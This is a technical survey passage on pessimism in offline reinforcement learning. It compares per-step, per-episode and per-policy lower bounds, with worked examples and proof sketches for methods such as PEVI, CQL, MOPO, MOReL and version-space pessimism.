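# Pessimism per step, per episode or per policy in safe decision making

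## Pessimism, and the three places it can enter a decision

In decision theory, pessimism is a rule for choosing among options of uncertain value. The decision maker gives each option a low estimate that is still consistent with the evidence, then picks the option with the highest such estimate. Researchers have studied the rule extensively in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. It matters most there when the program has to learn from old records and cannot try actions itself.

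For a single choice, the rule is complete. For a task with many steps, we must also choose whether the low estimate applies to each step, to one whole run of the task, or to the policy, meaning the rule of behaviour that the decision maker follows on every run. This unit is the granularity of the pessimism, and it can change behaviour a lot. A delivery robot that assumes the worst at each of the 100 crossings on its route may never leave the depot. A robot with the same data that assumes the worst about the trip as a whole may set off, since all 100 crossings are unlikely to be bad at once. Which robot is right depends on facts about the errors in the data, and most of this section works towards identifying those facts.

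### The model and its vocabulary

The usual model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy gives the action, or the chance of each action, in every situation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record of states and actions is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor below one per step, but the sums in this section are finite and undiscounted.

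A policy's return can be uncertain because of chance or because the model is not fully known. Someone who knows every number in the model still faces chance, like a gambler tossing a coin known to be fair. Theorists therefore usually compare policies by expected return, the average over all the trajectories that chance might produce. Not knowing the numbers is more like betting on a coin of unknown bias. More data reduces doubt about the bias but does not make a fair toss less random. Pessimism as defined above responds to doubt about the model, while risk measures such as CVaR, the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, can guard against bad luck even when the model is fully known.

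An uncertainty set contains every model, or every reward function, that the decision maker still considers possible. In Grand-Clément's first example, the set includes every probability within a small distance of each transition's observed frequency, and the distance is smaller where there are more observations. The cautious decision maker then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set. People often picture this as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the model that gives that policy its lowest return. The adversary is a device for calculation and does not imply that the world is hostile.

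### Why assume the worst at all

The case for pessimism is easiest to see in a bandit, an MDP with a single state, where the only decision is which "arm" to pull. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two arms. One pays 1 on average and the other pays 0, both with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The decision maker has N old records, of which N − 1 come from the good arm and one comes from the bad arm. The obvious rule is to pick the arm with the higher average. When N is large, the good arm's average is close to 1, so the bad arm looks better if its single draw exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The rule's average loss therefore settles near 0.16, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.075 however large N is. More records don't remove the loss because they all come from the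 good arm.

More options make this worse. If ten bad arms have one record each, the chance that at least one of them shows a draw above 1 is about 82%. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which the best arm always returns exactly 1/2 and the others return 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so a poor arm that was pulled once and returned 1 has a perfect record.

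The standard remedy is to rank arms by a lower confidence bound, which is the average minus a penalty for having little data. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the penalty for an arm with n records is √(2 log(4A/δ) / n), where A is the number of arms and δ is the chance of failure the decision maker will tolerate. Four times the data halves the penalty. The logarithm is there because the bounds must hold for all arms at once. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.2 for an arm with one record and about 0.03 for an arm with 10,000. The bad arm is now chosen only if its single draw exceeds about 4.15, which happens about once in 60,000 tries.

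To see why this works, suppose every arm is worth at least its lower bound. The rule picks the arm with the highest lower bound, so the chosen arm is worth at least the lower bound of the best arm. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best arm's true value and its lower bound. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, conclude more generally that the guarantee depends only on how far the rule underestimates the best option. Ignorance about the other arms does not weaken the guarantee. If the best arm has few records, the same argument holds with any decent, well-recorded arm in its place. For the bandit, Rashidinejad and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss that shrinks like √(C/N), up to a logarithm, where C is one divided by the best arm's share of the data.

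The argument also applies to options other than arms. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, apply it to whole policies. They build a set of reward functions that very probably contains the true one, score each policy by its lowest value over the set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The case for pessimism is weaker than these results suggest. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied rules that add a multiple of 1/√n to each arm's average, where n is the number of records for that arm. A negative multiple gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plain average, and a positive multiple gives an optimistic rule that favours arms with few records. When the number of records per arm is fixed, all of these rules have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic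 factor of the best that any rule can achieve. They differ in particular cases. If the records cover only bad arms, the pessimistic rule chooses one of those, while the optimistic rule chooses an untried arm and does better.

This kind of dataset is unusual, which favours pessimism. Xiao and colleagues supposed that a random subset of k arms has plentiful data and the rest have one record each. The pessimistic rule then had a smaller loss bound than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which for two arms guarantees only an even chance. Old records also tend to come from people or programs that were trying to do well, which favours pessimism further. To justify pessimism formally, Xiao and colleagues needed a new criterion, which weighs the loss in each problem against the difficulty of estimating the best achievable value there.

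The rule can also be overcautious, losing value because its estimate is lower than the evidence requires. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) gives an example in which the decision maker keeps acting after the old data run out. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a noisy arm gives more on average. If the noisy arm's early average falls below 0.5, the lower-confidence-bound rule chooses the fixed arm in every later round, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

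### Step, episode and policy

Suppose a task has T steps, and we know its transition probabilities but not its rewards. Let R be the set of reward functions that remain possible. For a given policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The low estimate can enter in three places.

| Level | Low estimate of the policy's return | When the imagined adversary picks from R |
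|---|---|---|
| Step | E[ Σₜ min over r of r(sₜ, aₜ) ] | Afresh at every step, after seeing the state and action |
| Episode | E[ min over r of Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] | Once per episode, after seeing the whole trajectory |
| Policy | min over r of E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] | Once for good, after seeing the policy but before any episode |

The three estimates always come in the same order:

E[ Σₜ min over r ] ≤ E[ min over r of Σₜ ] ≤ min over r of E[ Σₜ ]

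The step estimate is at most the episode estimate, because an adversary who may change the reward function at every step can do at least as much harm as one who must keep a single function for the whole episode. On any trajectory, every reward function in R gives each step at least the lowest reward that R allows there, so its total is at least the sum of those lowest rewards. This includes the function with the smallest total on that trajectory, and averaging over trajectories preserves the inequality.

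The episode estimate is never higher than the policy estimate. For any reward function in R, the smallest total over R on each trajectory is at most the total under that function, so the average of the smallest totals is at most that function's average total. This holds for every function in R, including the one with the lowest average. An adversary who can choose a different reward function for each trajectory after seeing the outcome is at least as harmful as one who must choose a single function in advance.

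If R contains the true reward function, all three estimates are lower bounds on the true expected return, because the policy estimate is a lower bound and the other two are never higher than it. The three are equal if R is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can set the reward of each state and action separately, because R then contains a single function that gives every state and action its lowest reward. They differ when a low reward for one state and action rules out a low reward for another.

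Li and colleagues use the inequality between per-episode and per-policy penalties in a setting where each episode is a single choice in a randomly drawn situation. The penalty on a policy's average features (the numbers describing its situations and actions) is never larger than the average of the penalties on each situation. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but not when each situation has its own penalty.

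A small example, adapted from one of Grand-Clément's, shows how all three levels differ. In each episode, an agent chooses twice between pressing a left button and a right button. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which and does not see the rewards.

| Policy | Step | Episode | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
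| Left, then right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin toss each time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

With pessimism per step, the agent assumes that whichever button it presses is the dead one, so it values all policies equally. With pessimism per episode, it prefers to press each button once. With pessimism per policy, it is indifferent between that and tossing a coin, since both earn 1 on average whichever button pays.

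However, the two policies are not equally safe. Pressing each button once earns exactly 1 in every episode, while the coin tosser earns nothing in a quarter of episodes, even though its policy-level bound is 1. A higher bound is a better guarantee about the average, but it does not make the policy safer in a single episode. The episode-level figure of 0.5 is also an average, taken over worst cases, and the episodes that earn nothing fall below it.

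### A hundred steps

The gaps between the levels can be large. In one example, a task has 100 steps, each with an estimated reward of 1 and a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.25. The decision maker allows for two standard errors. The trajectory is assumed to be the same every time, so the episode and policy levels give the same answer and only the step level differs.

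Pessimism per step counts each step as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives 50 for the task. A bound on the total subtracts two standard errors of the total from the same estimate of 100. If the errors at any two steps have correlation c, the standard error of the total is 0.25 × √(100 + 9,900c).

| Errors at different steps | Standard error of the total | Lower bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel exactly | 0 | 100 |
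| Independent | 2.5 | 95 |
| Correlation 0.1 | 8.3 | 83.5 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 17.8 | 64.5 |
| Fully shared | 25 | 50 |

How much the choice of granularity matters depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Errors are fully shared if, for example, one badly calibrated instrument scored every step. The bad case is then bad at all 100 steps, and pessimism per step is exactly right. If the decision maker knows the total and is unsure only how it divides among the steps, the errors cancel, and pessimism per step halves a value that is not in doubt. If the errors are independent, the figure of 50 lies twenty standard errors below the estimate, which is more cautious than any ordinary standard requires.

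The difference between the two methods grows with the length of the task. With 10,000 steps and independent errors, pessimism per step still subtracts half of the estimated value, while the bound on the total subtracts half of one per cent. In the 100-step task, the step-level figure falls further if the decision maker wants all 100 step bounds to hold at once, with the confidence that two standard errors give for one. Each step then needs an allowance of about 3.5 standard errors, which lowers the task's pessimistic value to about 12.

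The bound on the total is not always the better choice, because its advantage depends on knowing how the errors are related, which is often the hardest thing to know. Estimates that come from one dataset or one learned model can easily share errors, and in the table a correlation of only 0.1 more than triples the necessary allowance, from 5 to 16.5. If the decision maker assumes the errors are independent when they are fully shared, the true total falls below the supposed bound of 95 about 42% of the time, instead of the intended 2% or so. Pessimism per step is overcautious partly because it works without knowing how the errors are related.

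### Three senses of exploitability

People also worry that a decision rule can be exploited, and the word covers losses from three sources that call for different defences.

One source is an optimiser that exploits estimation errors. As in the bandit problem, nobody intends any harm, but searching for the highest estimate also favours the largest overestimates. Lower confidence bounds protect against this as long as the penalties reflect the real errors. If a bound on the total wrongly treats errors as independent, the search will tend to settle on policies whose shared errors inflate their estimates. The two-standard-error allowance in the 100-step example suits one total that the decision maker chose in advance, and a search over many policies needs a wider allowance.

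An opponent who knows the decision rule can exploit it. The penalty in a lower confidence bound depends on the number of records, so an opponent who can delete three quarters of an arm's records doubles its penalty, and may push the decision maker to another arm without changing either arm's reward. An opponent can also exploit a predictable policy. If the opponent can decide which button gives a reward after learning the agent's policy, an agent that always presses left gets nothing, however accurate its estimates, while one that tosses a coin gets half of the maximum on average whatever the opponent does.

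The last source is the agent's own inconsistent choices. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, a single decision and an unknown number t between 0 and 1. The episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In B, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble on a reward of 2t − 1. The best cautious plan is to gamble half of the time in B, which guarantees an expected return of 1/4 because the gamble's reward is high when A's is low. But an agent that recalculates the worst case once it is in B no longer counts A's reward, which would offset the gamble's losses. The gamble's worst case is now a loss of 1, so the agent takes the certain 0. Judged from the start, an agent that always reconsiders in this way can guarantee only 0, so it loses 1/4 of guaranteed return even with no opponent and no error in its estimates.

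## Penalties on each state and action in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further trials. The lower-confidence-bound rule for bandits extends to this setting. In a bandit, the penalty accounts for uncertainty about one arm's reward. In a task with many steps, an action also leads to a new state, so the penalty must also account for uncertainty about which state comes next. Many offline methods therefore give each state-action pair its own penalty, then plan as if the penalties were real losses of reward.

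### Pessimistic value iteration

The standard version is pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI, which Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* It modifies value iteration, the textbook method that works out the value of each state backwards from the end of the task. Suppose an episode has H steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state at step h is the expected total reward from there on, so all values after the last step are zero. PEVI goes from step H back to step 1 and does the following at each step h:

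1. It fits the backup, which is the expected reward for a state s and action a plus the expected value of the next state. The fit is a regression on the dataset, and it uses the values already computed for step h + 1.
2. It subtracts a penalty b(s, a). Researchers often call this a bonus, because algorithms that can explore add the same quantity to make unfamiliar actions attractive.
3. It clips the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the least and the most that the remaining steps can pay.
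4. It acts greedily. The policy takes the action with the highest penalised value, and that value becomes the value of the state.

With B̂ for the estimated backup and V̂ for the computed values, one round is:

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = clip[ B̂V̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) − bₕ(s, a) ],  V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of Q̂ₕ(s, a)

The penalty b need only be large enough that, with high probability, the estimated backup differs from the true one by at most b at every state, action and step at once. The policy that collected the data may have changed along the way, or even chosen its actions adversarially, as long as the rewards and next states came from the task itself.

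Under this condition, V̂ is never higher than the true value of the policy that PEVI returns. The proof is by induction, working backwards from the end of the episode, where both are zero. Suppose the claim holds in every state at step h + 1. For any state and action at step h, the penalised estimate is at most the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁, because the penalty covers the whole estimation error. (Clipping at zero preserves this bound, since the true backup cannot be negative.) Since V̂ₕ₊₁ is at most the policy's true value at step h + 1, its true backup is at most the true value of taking the action and then following the policy. The claim therefore holds at step h, and by induction at every step back to step 1.

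The same condition limits how much the policy can lose. Take any other policy π for comparison. The estimated backup may be too low by b, and the algorithm subtracts another b, so each round lowers the value of a pair by at most 2b. The greedy choice can only raise V̂. Following π through the episode and adding up the shortfalls gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π[ bₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where π̂ is the learned policy, J is the expected return and E_π is the average over the trajectories of π. Only the pairs that π visits enter the bound, so ignorance about the rest of the task does not weaken it, just as with the arms of a bandit. PEVI can also do better than the policy that collected the data. A logging policy that often takes a poor action hurts its own return, but the many records of that action do not weaken the guarantee.

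As in the bandit, the lower bound stops a greedy search from exploiting estimation errors. The uncertainty along the comparison policy remains, and Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove it without more data.

### The size of the penalty

In a small task, the penalty can be a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the pair, just as for an arm. Larger tasks have too many pairs for this, so the method has to generalise from one pair to another. The best-understood case is the linear MDP. A list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), describes each pair, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. The backup is then linear in φ as well, and the penalty is

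b(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

The matrix Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step. The square root is large when φ points in a direction that few records share. For example, if there are 99 records, all with features (1, 0), the square root is 0.1 for a new pair with the same features and 1 for a pair with features (0, 1). It is 0.80 for a pair with features (0.6, 0.8), so partial overlap with the data lowers it only a little. If every pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to the bandit penalty, β/√(n + 1).

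The multiplier β is of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor. It grows with H because an error in predicting the next state can distort the estimate of all the rewards still to come. When the data cover the features that the best policy encounters, Jin and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times d^(3/2)H²/√K, also up to a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

### Penalties inside a learned model

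Another approach is to learn a simulator that predicts rewards and next states, and to build the pessimism into it. Two such methods appeared in 2020. In MOPO, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a), where r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the simulator's error at (s, a), and λ sets how heavily that error is penalised. An ordinary learning algorithm, with no added pessimism, then trains in the simulator. If λu is at least as large as the error in value that a wrong prediction causes, the return of every policy in the penalised simulator is a lower bound on its true return, by the same induction as for PEVI.

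MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, classifies each state-action pair as familiar or unfamiliar. The learned model determines the next state after a familiar pair. An unfamiliar pair sends the simulated agent to an absorbing state, where it stays and receives a very low reward until the episode ends.

The two designs can give the same policy quite different values. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, with a 1% chance at each step of meeting an unfamiliar state-action pair. If MOPO subtracts 5 for each unfamiliar pair, the policy is worth 95. If MOReL's bad state gives 0 reward, the policy is worth about 63, because meeting an unfamiliar pair also forfeits every later reward. If unfamiliar pairs really do end all later reward, 63 is about right and 95 is too high to be a lower bound. If most of them are harmless, MOReL is too pessimistic.

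### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoided estimating uncertainty altogether in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CQL, fits an action-value function Q, but adds a term to the loss that pushes down the values of actions the current policy π would take and pushes up the values of actions in the data. Let π_D(a|s) be the share of the records in state s that contain action a. With a table of values and plenty of data, the fit minimises the following in each state:

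η ( E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − backup)² ]

Here η sets the strength of the push, and E_π and E_D average over the actions of the policy and of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = backup − η ( π(a|s)/π_D(a|s) − 1 )

Actions that the policy takes more often than the data lose value, and those it takes less often gain value. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the policy picks each action half the time. With η = 1, A's value rises by 0.44 and B's falls by 4, so the average under the policy falls by 1.78. In general, this average changes by −η Σₐ (π − π_D)²/π_D, which is never positive.

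Backward induction then shows that the policy's expected value in each state is a lower bound on its true value. This doesn't hold for every individual action value, since A's value in the example went up. With limited data, the bound holds only if η is large enough to outweigh sampling error.

The early proofs for CQL covered only tables of values. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, gave the first guarantee for general function approximation. They analysed a form of CQL in which the policy also pays for departing from a reference policy, at a price α per unit of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. One class of functions, F, has to contain the optimal action values, and a second class, G, has to contain the backup of every function in F. The states recorded at each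 step must also follow the distribution that the previous step's records would lead to. With probability 1 − δ, the loss, counting the price of departure, is then at most of order

(H⁴/α²) · ( λH² log(|F||G|/δ)/n + HC/λ )

Here n is the number of records, λ is the weight that CQL puts on fitting the backup, and C is the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. A larger λ shrinks one term of the bound and enlarges the other. With the best λ, the bound scales as √(C/n), but finding that λ requires knowing C. Setting λ to √n doesn't require knowing C, but the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C.

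If Q fits the backup well, the gaps between each state's value and the value of the recorded action add up to the inflation of the estimates over the episode. CQL's conservatism keeps these gaps small, which keeps the estimated value of the initial state low. Liu and colleagues prove that this one estimate is at most slightly above the true optimal value. PEVI's guarantee is stronger because it bounds the learned policy's own value from below in every state.

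A low value at the start does not always produce a cautious choice, as another of their examples shows. The data leave two possibilities for the values of actions x and y. Either x is worth 1 and y is worth 0, or x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. A method that adopts the possibility with the lowest optimal value picks the second and takes y, which loses 1 if the first is true. A method that computes a separate lower bound for each action gets 0.49 for x and 0 for y, so it takes x and loses at most 0.02.

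In the CQL theorem, the penalty for departing from the reference policy limits this danger. Liu and colleagues prove that efficient learning can be impossible without this penalty or some other condition, such as a clear gap between the best action and the next best. In their counterexample, the data cover the best policy well and there are only four candidate functions.

The first experiments did not settle which form works best. Rashidinejad and colleagues summarised benchmark results up to 2021, which used datasets with different mixes of skilled and unskilled behaviour. Methods without a learned model, such as CQL, did better on data from near-experts, while methods with a learned model did better on data from random behaviour. This pattern describes the algorithms of that time, and it did little to help practitioners choose a method because they often do not know how good the logged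 behaviour was.

### What the per-step form makes easy

Dynamic programming still works when the penalty applies to each state-action pair. PEVI solves one regression for each of the H steps and never searches over whole policies. It also pools data from different trajectories that pass through the same pair.

Jiang and Xie show the advantage of working step by step with a task that has one state and two actions. The logging policy chooses either action with equal probability at each step, and we want to evaluate a policy that always takes the first action. A method that reweights whole trajectories and ignores states learns only from trajectories that match this policy at every step, which is about one in a million when there are 20 steps. A method that works step by step can use half of all the recorded steps.

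The agent's value estimate is also a lower bound at every state the policy may reach, including unusual states reached through bad luck. An agent that recalculates its plan halfway gets the same plan, because the penalised value of a state does not depend on how the agent got there. The per-step form therefore avoids losses from inconsistent choices.

This protection is limited in regions with almost no data, where the penalties can exceed all the reward the agent could still collect. Clipping then sets the value of every action to zero. The lower bound is still correct, but the agent can no longer use it to tell a sensible action from a terrible one. PEVI protects the agent mainly by keeping it out of such regions, and helps little once the agent is in one.

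### Where the per-step form breaks

The penalties add up over the episode even when the errors behind them would partly cancel, as in the 100-step example. In PEVI's bound, one factor of H comes from this sum and another from β. If a task becomes ten times longer and d stays the same, guaranteeing the same fraction of the maximum return takes 100 times as many recorded episodes. This is a worst-case figure, and a real task may need far fewer, but the algorithm subtracts the full penalties even when the real errors are small.

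Neural networks cause a different difficulty because there is no general formula for the penalty the proof needs, which must cover the error at every state-action pair at once. Linear models have such a formula, and Jin and colleagues extend it to kernel methods, which can represent many nonlinear functions. A common substitute for neural networks is to train several on the same data and use their disagreement as the penalty. However, networks with similar designs can agree on a wrong answer where data are scarce, and the supposed lower bound is then too high where the penalty is most needed.

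The penalised function can also fall outside the class of functions that the method can fit. Jiang and Xie explain that learning by repeated regression needs a class that contains both the true value function and the backup of each estimate, because each regression aims at the backup of the previous estimate. PEVI's estimate is not linear, because it subtracts a square root from a linear function and clips the result at both ends. This is harmless in a linear MDP, where the backup of any function is linear in φ. In other settings, a class that contains the backups of its own members may not contain the backup of a penalised function. The regression then has an error that more data will not remove.

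Even in the linear case, the penalised values at step h + 1 depend on the same data as the regression at step h, so the error bound has to hold for every function those values could be. This contributes a factor of d to β. Jin and colleagues reduce this factor to √d by using a separate part of the dataset for each step, which leaves fewer records for each regression.

### Sparse problems

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) shows a drawback of pointwise penalties in linear tasks with more features than recorded trajectories, where only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions. If those s features were known, the method could compute the penalty from them alone. They are unknown, so a safe penalty has to be the largest one over all sets of 2s features (s for the true weights and s for the estimated ones), and the method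 has to take this maximum separately at each state-action pair.

The worst set can therefore change from one state-action pair to the next, although the truly relevant set stays the same. The average of the maximum for each pair is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, for the same reason that an adversary who chooses again at every step does at least as much harm as one who chooses once. In an example by Tran and colleagues with random zero-one features, the squared penalty is up to twice what it would be for one fixed set.

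The difference can be much greater. Suppose each state-action pair has one active feature out of 10,000, all equally common, and five features matter, so that the sets contain ten. The pointwise penalty has to treat the active feature as relevant at every pair. A fixed set of ten features includes the active one at only one pair in 1,000, so the average pointwise penalty is 1,000 times larger than the average for a fixed set. A loss bound built from pointwise penalties can easily exceed the maximum return, in which case it guarantees nothing.

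PEVI needs penalties at every state-action pair because it chooses its policy after computing the values, and a greedy policy will favour any pair whose value is still too high. Tran and colleagues reverse the order with an actor-critic method, in which the actor sets the policy and the critic evaluates it. For each policy, the critic computes the lowest value at the initial state that is consistent with the data, and the actor then shifts towards actions with high values under the critic's estimate. The estimate has to be a lower bound only at the initial state, so the method is pessimistic about the policy as a whole.

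The loss is of order H²N^(−1/4)√(κs), up to logarithms, where N is the number of trajectories and κ measures how well the data cover the best policy's features. It depends on the number of irrelevant features only through a logarithm. The detailed theorems have H³ in place of H², and one of them has s^(3/4) in place of √s. Halving the loss takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at PEVI's rate. No known method runs the critic in polynomial time when coverage is this weak, so for now the result shows what can be learned from the data in principle and does not provide a practical replacement.

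Tran and colleagues also allow an opponent to rewrite a fraction ε of the trajectories. This adds a loss of order H³√(κsε) that remains however much data the learner has. They show that the step-by-step method works without a penalty if the data instead cover every direction of the feature space well, so whether the learner needs pessimism depends more on coverage than on sparsity alone.

### Is pessimism optimal?

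Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as minimax optimal, meaning that its worst-case loss is close to the smallest any method can achieve. They prove that every algorithm has some linear task and dataset on which its loss is, on average, at least a constant fraction of the square roots in PEVI's penalty, summed along the best policy. This lower bound matches PEVI's guarantee except for the multiplier β, which is of order dH.

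The result of Jin and colleagues is compatible with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that greedy and optimistic bandit rules are also nearly minimax optimal, because the two results consider different worst cases. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records per arm, so their worst case includes problems in which the arm with one record is the best. No rule can reliably identify these problems, so all the rules do about equally badly. Jin and colleagues measure the loss against how well the data cover the best policy, so a problem with poor coverage already counts as hard. Greedy rules can still fail on problems that are easy by this standard, such as the two-armed example with one lucky record.

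Minimax optimality alone does not justify pessimism, because other rules can also be minimax optimal. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is best in every environment. Any algorithm that does as well as possible in one environment has an arbitrarily larger loss in some other environment. The case for pessimism therefore depends mainly on good behaviour being well represented in the data.

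When the data are very good, however, plain imitation, which picks the arm with the most records, can do better than the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best arm supplies more than half of the N records on average, the loss from imitation shrinks exponentially with N, while their bound on the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks only like 1/√N. With 100 records and an average share of two thirds, their bound on the loss from imitation is about 0.003. A very heavy penalty would turn the pessimistic rule into imitation, but the rule would then do badly on data with a smaller share of the best arm. They prove that no single penalty setting is optimal in both cases.

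This conflict arises only in the simple bandit. When the decision maker must choose an arm in each of two or more situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that one pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for every mix of expert and other data. They prove an almost equally strong result for full MDPs, where the loss of their pessimistic method falls like 1/N on near-expert data and like √(C/N) when the data cover the best policy less closely.

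## Lower bounds on the value of a whole policy

Unlike PEVI, a method that fixes a policy before evaluating it needs only one lower bound, on the policy's return from the start of the task. Ranking policies by this bound is usually less pessimistic than adding up a penalty at every step, and it works under weaker assumptions about the task. But the method has to search over whole policies, and its estimates are cautious only at the starting state.

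### Keeping every value function that fits the data

Xie, Cheng and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They consider tasks that may run forever, in which each reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, for some γ below 1. The true value function Q^π of a policy π gives the expected discounted return from taking an action in a state and then following π. It equals its own backup, in which the next state's value is multiplied by γ and π picks the next action. For any other function f, the difference between f and its backup is the Bellman error.

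The learner starts with a class F of candidate value functions and a class Π of candidate policies, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each policy π, it keeps the functions in F whose mean squared Bellman error on the data is at most a small threshold ε. These functions form the version space F_π.
2. It finds the lowest value that any function in F_π gives to π at the initial state s₀.
3. It chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

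In symbols, the rule is π̂ = argmax over π of min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π). Because it takes a separate minimum for each policy, it chooses the safer action, x, in the earlier example with actions x and y.

The Bellman error can't be read directly from the records, because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with no reward and no discounting. The action's correct value is 5, but this differs by 5 from the value of the next state on every record. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves in predicting the same targets. This works if F contains the backup of each of its members, a condition called completeness.

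Completeness isn't enough for PEVI, because its penalised values can fall outside F. The usual remedy is to require that F contain the backup of every possible function. Jiang and Xie show that for a linear class this requirement holds only in linear MDPs. The version-space method doesn't subtract anything from a value function, so it doesn't need the stronger condition. It needs completeness only for the policy it is compared with, and for every other policy F only has to contain the true value function.

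### The proof in three steps

Let lo(π) and hi(π) be the lowest and highest values that functions in π's version space give π at the initial state. Suppose the threshold ε is of order V² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, where V is the largest possible return and n is the number of records. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q^π is in its version space for every policy π, so the true return J(π) lies between lo(π) and hi(π).

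1. Since J(π) is at most hi(π) and J(π̂) is at least lo(π̂), the loss J(π) − J(π̂) is at most hi(π) − lo(π̂).
2. The learner chose π̂ because its lowest value was the highest, so lo(π̂) is at least lo(π). The loss is therefore at most hi(π) − lo(π), which no longer involves the learned policy.
3. For any function f, the gap f(s₀, π) − J(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error of f over the states and actions that π visits. The functions behind hi(π) and lo(π) both have small Bellman errors on the data, so hi(π) and lo(π) are close if the data cover what π visits.

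The identity in the last step comes from following one trajectory. The value of f at each new state appears once in a prediction and once in a target, with opposite signs, so these values cancel and leave only the value at the start, the rewards and the Bellman errors.

The result is a loss of at most order

V/(1 − γ) · √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over functions in F, of the mean squared Bellman error on π's visits to the mean squared Bellman error on the data. C is at most the largest ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data, and it can be much smaller. For example, if no function in F distinguishes two states, records of one count as records of the other.

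C can still be infinite if π sometimes goes where there are no data. For this case, Xie and colleagues split the visits of π into a covered part, which contributes a bound like the one above, and an uncovered part, which contributes only as much as the functions in the version space disagree there. The split is used only in the proof, so nobody has to choose it in advance, and the guarantee holds for whichever split gives the smallest bound. Several earlier algorithms had a threshold for "enough data" as a setting, which is awkward offline because there is no reliable way to tune it.

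### Why one worst case is milder than many

The lower bound lo(π) comes from a single function that roughly fits the data everywhere, so a low value at one state affects the function's values elsewhere. By contrast, a penalty at each state-action pair allows a different worst case for each pair.

A linear example shows how much this matters. At some step, a policy meets two state-action pairs equally often: A, with features (0.8, 0.6), and B, with features (0.8, −0.6). The value is a weighted sum of the features, and the two weights estimated from the data have errors e = (e₁, e₂). The data contain many records about the first feature and few about the second, so the possible errors are those with e₁² + 0.01e₂² ≤ 1, or eᵀΣe ≤ 1 with Σ = diag(1, 0.01).

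| Error in the weights | Change in value at A | Change at B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.13, −9.91), the worst for A | −6.05 | +5.84 | −0.11 |
| (−0.13, +9.91), the worst for B | +5.84 | −6.05 | −0.11 |
| (−1, 0), the worst for the policy | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A per-step method subtracts 6.05 at both A and B, although no single error in the weights could lower both by that much. The error that most lowers the value at A raises the value at B by almost the same amount. A policy-level method subtracts 0.8 from the estimated average, which is the most that a single error could lower it.

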